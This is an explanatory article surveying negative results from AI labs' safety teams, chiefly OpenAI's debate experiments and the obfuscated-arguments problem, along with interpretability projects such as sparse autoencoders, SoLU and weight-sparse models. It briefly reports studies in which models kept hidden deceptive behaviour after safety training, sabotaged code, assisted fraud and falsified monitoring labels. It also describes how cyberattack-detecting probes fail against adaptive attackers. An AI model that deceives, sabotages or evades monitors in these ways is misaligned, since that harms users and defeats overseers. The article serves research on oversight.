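# Negative results and abandoned research directions disclosed by AI labs' safety teams

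## What counts as a disclosed negative result

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain what AI models do from their internal workings, announced that it was putting less work into sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting those workings into parts that a person can name. The team had invested heavily in the tool, but when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried it on a practical task, detecting users with harmful intent, a much simpler classifier did better.

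Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ teams to make those models safe. A disclosed negative result is a public statement by one of these teams that a method it had invested in did not work, or that it has stopped pursuing such a method. Outsiders' findings that a lab's method fails may teach the field just as much, but they do not count because the lab did not disclose them.

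### Four kinds of bad news

Safety teams publish several kinds of bad news, and readers easily run them together.

The clearest case is a method that performs worse than a baseline, the simple existing method it has to beat. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper urging machine-learning researchers to publish more failures, formally defines a result as negative if experiments cannot overturn the assumption that a proposed method predicts no better than existing methods on the relevant problems. A tie therefore counts as negative too, which makes sense when the new method needs more resources. The definition also covers established methods that turn out worse than people expected. In a small example from an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying "ghost grads", a technique from Anthropic for reviving the dead parts of a sparse autoencoder.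 The technique did worse than the older remedy, resampling. An adjustment made it competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

A team can also stop a project without any experiment having failed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that Google DeepMind's safety team used to favour conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superhuman AI, and avoided the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, the company's main model. The team now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because it has come to think that current models resemble the future ones it worries about. This change came from a shift in the team's views rather than a failed experiment. A team can also deprioritise a line of research, which means putting less effort into it without ruling out a return. Smith and colleagues used that word for their work on sparse autoencoders,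 and wrote that they were not committing to giving up on them.

Other methods stay in use although their developers admit a limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Google runs classifiers of this type on Gemini today. The paper also reports that classifiers trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones until the team redesigned the classifiers, and that even the improved versions do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The method has not been abandoned, but its deployment does not prove that it is sound.

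Lost comparisons, stopped projects and admitted limits are negative results about safety methods, whereas bad behaviour in a model is a finding about the model. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI. Those findings are alarming, but if anything the method used to look for such behaviour succeeded, because it found some.

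The line between a finding about a model's behaviour and a finding about a method's limits can blur. In its January 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic deliberately trained models to be secretly malicious and then applied safety training, but the deception persisted. Although the study describes how models behaved, it reports a limit of a method because the safety training fell short. In such cases, it helps to ask what the researchers were testing.

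### Who the teams are and where they publish

Most of this work at Google DeepMind comes from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar describe as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The team includes the interpretability researchers behind the March 2025 announcement. Anthropic lists separate teams for alignment (keeping models helpful, honest and harmless), interpretability, societal impacts and "frontier red teaming", which studies the implications of the newest models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI has teams named Alignment and Safety Systems, though *Hello World*, the opening post of its alignment blog, describes safety research as shared among many teams.

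These teams often disclose negative results outside their formal papers. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog carries research notes and early findings that the team thinks do not warrant a full publication. OpenAI compares its own blog to a lab notebook, for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a paper. Interpretability teams also publish periodic updates, which are even more casual. Anthropic asks readers of its *Circuits Updates* (2025) to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind modelled its progress update on Anthropic's and promised a mixture of first steps, replications and negative results that had not met the team's bar for a paper.

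Google DeepMind's researchers have posted most of their informal work on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One researcher there explained why in a comment on *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch of OpenAI's blog, arguing that a separate company website mostly helps the company's reputation and does little for readers. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only established researchers can take part directly. In 2026 the safety team was also publishing on Substack, a newsletter service.

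Labs also issue system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Google publishes similar reports on severe risks, such as the one on Gemini 3 Pro, under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. One would expect documents like these to describe the limits of tests still in use.

Where a lab publishes a negative result affects whether people find it. Smith and colleagues introduced their March 2025 findings as snippets that they did not consider a good fit for a paper, so someone who searched only conference proceedings would have missed the announcement.

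### The technical ideas

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called **activations**, for every token. In an imaginary model with three numbers per token, the token "lock" in "how do I pick a lock" might have the activations (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) at one layer and quite different ones at the next. Real models use thousands of numbers per token. These numbers are unlabeled, and interpretability research is largely an attempt to work out what they represent.

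**Superposition.** Working out what each number stands for on its own often fails because a single neuron (one position in the list) responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built tiny networks at Anthropic to show how this can happen. One network had to store five features (properties of the input) in only two numbers. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

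Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. On the two farther corners the false reading is about −0.81, which the network can filter out by setting negative values to zero. When features rarely occur together, the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the remaining interference. Storing more concepts than there are neurons is called superposition. To try to undo it, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry, or latent, will stand for one concept. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

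**Linear probes.** A probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks one property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. For a linear probe the whole calculation is

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·x means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Suppose there are only two activations, and training has settled on w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A prompt with activations (0.5, 1) scores 0.75 − 1 − 1 = −1.25. If the cut-off is zero, the probe flags only the prompt that scored 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea as a way to see what each layer of a network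 contributes. Its attraction for safety work is the price. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill, whereas a second language model reading every conversation could double it.

A new method's score means little without the score of a simple alternative, or baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can produce absurd results. Suppose a program solves an equation to high precision in 100 seconds and to rough precision in one second. Comparing the rough run with the precise run would make the program seem a hundred times faster than itself. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) use a similar example in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, a review of AI methods for simulating fluids, to argue that new methods should be compared with an efficient existing method, at either equal accuracy or equal running time. In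 interpretability, that existing method is often a linear probe, which is hard to beat.

**Training data and out-of-distribution data.** A classifier can do well for a silly reason. Smith and colleagues took their harmless prompts from one dataset and their harmful ones from another, and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. The harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on that data could have scored well by treating a question mark as a sign of innocence. It would have scored well on fresh prompts from the same two datasets too, and then waved through the first harmful request phrased as a question. (They fixed the data.)

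An out-of-distribution test is meant to catch failures on data of a different kind from the training data, such as text from other sources or new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Sometimes length alone can break a classifier. Many probes score each token and take the average. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 5 and the other 999 score −1, the average is −0.994, and the high score no longer triggers a warning. One of the redesigned probes that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, so that a short harmful passage in a long document still registers.

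People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which stops working when the judges cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would still work then. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a model that has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, but also much debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people with no medical training, and no access to a doctor or a textbook, could get the model to give only sound advice. Doctors would mark the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version at Anthropic, in which non-experts answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone, and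 up to 36 points higher than they did without help.

Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The evidence is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a mainly academic study, found that reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. The effect on AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the team had tested only GPT-5.2, debate would have looked like a clear success for AI judges too.

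### What an unpublished failure costs

When a team quietly drops a method, the next team to think of it has no way of knowing it was tried. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, points out that the literature doesn't show this duplication, because a researcher who repeats an unpublished failure finds no record of it, while one who repeats a published success learns that somebody got there first. Karl and colleagues liken the field to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. In AI, the repeated work uses expensive computing time as well as researchers' time.

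Readers also end up rating the method too highly, since they see the wins and not the losses. In fluid simulation, McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared an AI method with a standard one, and 76 of them reported that the AI method won. Sixty of the 76 had used a weak baseline. When they reran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, the standard method came out ahead in seven. A literature can end up like this without anyone cheating, if people write up the good outcomes and choose comparisons that favor their method. The proportions may well differ in AI safety, but nothing about safety research obviously protects it from the same habits.

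A bare report of failure is not worth much either. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post on whether the field should keep a register of negative results, argues that a failed project is close to no evidence if readers doubt its authors' competence. Lee separates flawed experiments from sound experiments that found no effect, and adds a category for cases where nobody can tell which happened. Some of the most careful disclosures fall partly into that last category. Smith and colleagues found that their sparse autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe, but could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept.

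## OpenAI's debate experiments and the problem they could not fix, 2018–2020

OpenAI's researchers said in advance what failure would look like for debate between AI systems, which makes a failure more informative. In *Writeup*, a forum post about trials they ran in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues defined a positive result as a set of rules that works reliably on the hardest questions, against the most devious debaters. A negative result would ideally be a clearly defined problem that makes debate impossible for some class of questions, though a single trick that reliably won for the dishonest side would also count. A year later, the team's results fell between the two.

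### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play a zero-sum debate game as a method of scalable oversight. Two agents receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave more true, useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater makes the most damaging point available, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures. The full case for either place is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. The paper compares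 this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single move can still watch two professionals play, count the score at the end and learn who is probably better.

All of this depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, agents that train by playing against each other should learn that being honest is the winning strategy.

"AI Safety via Debate" supported the hope with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. It replaced the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. Given solutions to check, it can handle problems in the class NP. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem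 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half he chose, and so on until only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 splits.

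However, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and the theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The one experiment in OpenAI's 2018 debate work used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit, then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest one won 88.9% of the time. The company's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the experiments quite preliminary. It also warned that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, because they were not clever enough or believed what they wanted to believe.

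### Physics questions and human debaters

Language models in 2018 could not hold a proper debate, so the team had people play the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought and little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and another defended a worse one by any means available, in front of judges who knew less physics than either debater.

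The team first planned to show free-form debates to paid online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no arguments or only one explanation. The workers rushed, and debates still did not work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour. Barnes and colleagues then set a stricter goal than beating a baseline, which was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They ran debates, looked for the trick that had let the dishonest side win, changed the rules and ran more debates.

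Early on, dishonest debaters evaded awkward questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. One, asked about an iceberg of uneven density, stalled by asking what "density varying" meant and then asking another question. The team responded by making each side list explicit claims. The opponent objects to particular claims, the next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last, narrowest round wins the debate.

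That made ambiguity more of a problem. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

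The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute. If it commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with software. For human debaters, the team suggested approximations, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination also extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check.

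The team also found and fixed other faults. A debater could make several true claims that together left a false impression, which gave the honest side nothing false to attack, so the new rules let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Debaters could also benefit from overstating probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the exaggeration looks better than the honest estimate 98 times out of 100. The team changed the scoring so that the exaggerator would lose more on the two occasions when the claim proved false than they gained on the other 98.

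### A flaw that nobody can find

Even after the changes, the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not find a flaw in it. In a 2019 debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure) to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong, since without friction it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but when she argued the honest side she couldn't find the bad step.

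In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a general weakness of debate that they could not fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a few false steps, and neither side knows where they are. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This is a problem because honest debaters also need long arguments, and a dishonest opponent can say the same thing about those. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always in the dishonest one.

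Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot reliably tell which. A debater who could would be able to find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, and much of modern encryption relies on that being infeasible. The dishonest debater can also insist that the proof about the test contains a mistake somewhere.

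The authors meant the example only as an illustration and didn't think it would defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in a short proof is far easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is good evidence that there isn't one. The authors worried more about ordinary physics arguments, where nothing obvious separates the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

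In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater says that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both statements in the same way. In formal logic, a debater defending a false statement F chooses a statement A with even odds of being true and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of those is false, and nobody knows which. If the debater splits each of them again by the same method, exactly one of the resulting four is false. After eight rounds, exactly one of 256 statements is false.

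Spot checks don't help much against this. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten at random. The judge has a 5% chance of finding the false step and would have to check 190 steps to raise that to 95%. But if an argument needed at least 20 false steps to reach a wrong conclusion, the same ten checks would catch one about two times in three. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors would not make its conclusion wrong.

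Honest arguments in OpenAI's physics debates were often long. Two that the researchers laid out had reached 20 to 30 steps and were still far from complete. The judge also often needed to be at least 99% confident about a final step to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even a judge who was 99% sure of each of 200 independent steps should be only about 13% sure that all 200 were right.

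The team thought it could build such arguments for every physics question it had been studying, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In April 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the team had written a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could produce more. She said that the team had not shown this robustly by experiment, and that other people should not necessarily believe it. The evidence therefore consisted of a method and some worked examples, with no measured failure rate. It did not show that dishonest debaters could win reliably, which the team had named in advance as a negative result. Irving and others had raised the general worry years before, and the 2018 paper had explicitly assumed that the problem would not arise, but the trials showed that people could produce such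 arguments in plain language, on ordinary questions.

### What the team withdrew

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could confirm any claim supported by an argument humans could understand, even one far too long for anyone to read, because the debaters would examine only the disputed parts. Barnes and Christiano later called this hope overly optimistic. If debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters have enough resources to verify themselves.

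In complexity theory terms, this reduces debate's power from PSPACE or NEXP to a class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a complete proof, and Arthur, who has limited time and may toss coins, checks it. In practice, each debater writes out the whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker goes through it line by line. The argument can still be much longer than a person could read unaided, but debate loses the advantage it had in the prime-counting game, in which 30 moves could settle a question about a billion numbers.

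The loss matters because experts often know things for reasons that don't break down into steps. A physicist who has worked on hundreds of similar problems may be rightly 90% confident because an approach "feels" clean, and a layperson has no way to check that. AI models learn a great deal this way. Barnes's example in the interview was a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to argue about the rule's record on millions of past examples that it no longer has access to.

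Barnes and Christiano turned next to "learning the prior", or imitative generalization, which was meant to cover this kind of knowledge. Roughly, a model would put what it had learned from data into a form people could read, and people would use that to judge new cases. Barnes and Christiano thought theory or machine-learning experiments would suit the problem better than more trials with human debaters. By the time of the interview, Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano had left OpenAI to start a research organisation. Barnes said debate was "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", although many of its other faults had been fixable. OpenAI's best-known later work on supervising stronger systems, weak-to-strong supervision, had a weaker model label a stronger one's training data and did not use debate.

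### Attempts at a repair

Irving kept working on the theory with researchers at Google DeepMind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing. Under its rules, an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But debaters have to write out the full human-checkable argument, a requirement close to the position Barnes and Christiano had reached. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, where Irving also worked, took up debate as part of a wider plan. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things still needed for debate to give AI systems the right training signal.

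A candidate solution, prover-estimator debate, appeared in June 2025. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains it for forum readers. Alice still breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then challenges one of his estimates as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and a human judge rules on the last one. Alice earns points only by being right about the direction of Bob's errors.

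Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims and knows that one is false, but not which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, and if she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bob can make such estimates in general with not much more computing power than Alice has.

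The drawback is that a correct argument must be stable, meaning that it still holds when the probabilities of its sub-claims shift slightly. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the statement "most studies find that it works" is still true even if nearly a sixth of all studies are worthless. A long proof that needs every step, however, fails if one step is wrong. If Alice's only argument is correct but fragile, she loses. The rules still stop dishonest arguments from benefiting the debater on average, so they fail safely, but some true answers become impossible to defend.

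In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an error in the definition of stability had broken the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper. The original definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the others, whereas the corrected one uses each sub-claim's probability on its own. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

People disagreed from the start about how much the protocol resolves. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed that the authors would change it, though the July 2026 revision still carries it. Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, another participant, asked her why the result wasn't a significant advance if obfuscation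 could no longer help a liar and the only remaining trouble was that some honest arguments would fail.

Barnes answered that the original problem remained unsolved. Anyone can defeat obfuscated arguments by distrusting every argument that might be one, but the 2020 post had asked how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she thought the new protocol did not solve the examples given there. Her case is stronger on the 2020 problem, since the stability requirement excludes long chains in which every step must hold. Pfau's point still has some merit, because a training method that never rewards lying would be useful even if it sometimes failed to reward the truth, provided that most true answers have a stable argument. Nobody knows whether they do. Barnes acknowledged that her own human debaters may have used poor tactics and could have built more robust cases from independent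 lines of evidence.

Irving said in the same discussion that debate also requires Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to steer the debate toward arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues), by a partly overlapping team, gave a cleaner answer to what debate can and can't do. In its protocol, Alice makes an argument and Bob either shows that it is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen odds, for the next round. Suppose Alice says that a claim holds because most published papers support it, 66 out of 99. If she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, and a random pick catches one at least a quarter of the time. With three levels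 of such claims, a single debate exposes the lie with a probability of at least 1/64, and 192 repetitions expose it about 95% of the time. Checking everything would take about 970,000 human judgements. If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support her, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, because a single bad paper would cost her the majority.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate with stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the earlier result held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When every step of an argument must hold, the protocol takes as much work as checking everything. Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same conclusion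 from physics puzzles in 2020, without a proof. Getting around the limit would require exploiting how human judgement works internally, as some famous results about computer-checked proofs do with programs, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like code.

### Tests with weaker judges

Other researchers have meanwhile tested debate on language models, mostly by asking whether it helps a weak judge more than a simpler method does. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, including Google DeepMind's, judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That is a rather weak baseline, since the judge had no other adviser.

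Debate's gains also depend on what the judge can see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate did well in earlier tests where the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, so part of the benefit may have come from quoting the passage. Google DeepMind's 2024 tests covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, and the gains over consultancy were small or absent where the judge could see all the relevant information.

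Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultant in their baseline defended its own answer, so no model had to argue against its own assessment. Debate raised the judge's score (macro-F1, which weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally) by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models under the main set-up, and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

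They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique accounted for nearly all of the effect. This fits poorly with the 2018 idea that back-and-forth narrows a large dispute to a small one. However, the experiment did not train models to debate, so rebuttals might still matter for models trained to debate.

Carro and colleagues got their mixed results from debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. They accounted for what judges already believed, so that they would not mistake prior knowledge for an effect of debate. Human judges with lower confidence gained more. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) addresses the concern about bias that OpenAI raised at the outset. In its debates, language models use the same evidence from a detective story to accuse different suspects over six turns, and the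 judge has to name the culprit.

Barnes and Irving both doubt that the usual experiments will settle the matter. Irving wrote in 2025 that most studies since the original work had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and she wanted them to get the right answer very reliably, not just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The same result can meet the weaker standard and fail the stronger one. In Carro and colleagues' study, people improved clearly after reading a debate but still got more than four in ten answers wrong.

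## Interpretability and steering projects that fell short, 2022 to January 2025

In three projects between 2022 and early 2025, interpretability researchers also scaled back promising early findings after examining the data or the baseline more closely. Anthropic redesigned language models to make their neurons interpretable, one Google DeepMind team tried to work out exactly how a model recalls facts, and another tried to make Gemini more truthful by editing its activations.

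### Anthropic's readable neurons

Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. By 2022 Anthropic's researchers had worked out how very small attention-only models operate, but they had made little progress on MLPs because too many of the neurons were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

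The researchers also built the models, so they could try to design the problem away. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the formula that decides how strongly each MLP neuron fires. In a standard model, that depends only on the neuron's own input. With a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the neurons, and softmax turns that list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), from a concept with its own neuron, pass through almost unchanged, while inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1), from a concept spread evenly over four neurons, shrink to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Anthropic hoped this would push models to give each concept its own neuron.

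On its own, the change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. After the researchers added an extra LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

Some of the authors judged the readability of 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, skimming about 20 passages in which it fired strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

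In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. Neurons in large models may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or the design may work less well in deep networks.

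SoLU did help the team explore. Many neurons now made sense in the first MLP layer, where the team had previously understood almost nothing. They also found one neuron that seemed to fire on numbers only when they counted people, and three that each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch and Afrikaans).

The problem was the LayerNorm, which divides a layer's outputs by their own spread and so enlarges faint patterns. SoLU could suppress a concept spread over many neurons, and LayerNorm could then restore it after the point where the researchers read the neurons. One author checked this by sorting about a thousand passages by hand for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the passages that weakly activated the neuron included many more that did not fit this pattern. The check was informal and he was not blind to the conditions,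 but he thought the effect was too striking to be an illusion.

Elhage and colleagues disclosed all this in the original paper. They warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU neurons might wrongly believe they had found everything, but still considered the design an improvement because they understood more than before. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become less confident in the headline figure. They had judged neurons by their strongest firings, hoping that a single meaning there would indicate a single meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong firings easier to interpret, and they no longer thought this measure was a good guide for choosing between designs.

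In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers gave up on trying to train readable models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained that they had once expected such models to be possible and useful for research, even if they performed badly. They later trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This ruled out superposition, because the models could not spread a concept over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

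Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron. The training text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each predicts a different next token. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give A's token a probability of 1, but it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires on two features.

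The preference depends on how training measures error. The two arrangements in this example would tie under squared error, which language models do not train on. Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which do train on squared error, to untangle the activations of an ordinary model after its training. The one-neuron example proves that the incentive exists but does not show how strong it is in a large model. Bricken and colleagues concluded that design changes could not make a language model *fully* monosemantic, with one meaning per neuron. Their conclusion did not rule out that a different constraint could make a model much more readable.

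### OpenAI tries sparse weights

In November 2025 OpenAI returned to the idea of models that are readable by design, this time restricting the connections between neurons (the weights) far more than the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

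The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The parts that remained, called circuits, were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records whether it was single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text.

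Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about untested inputs is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a neuron would be.

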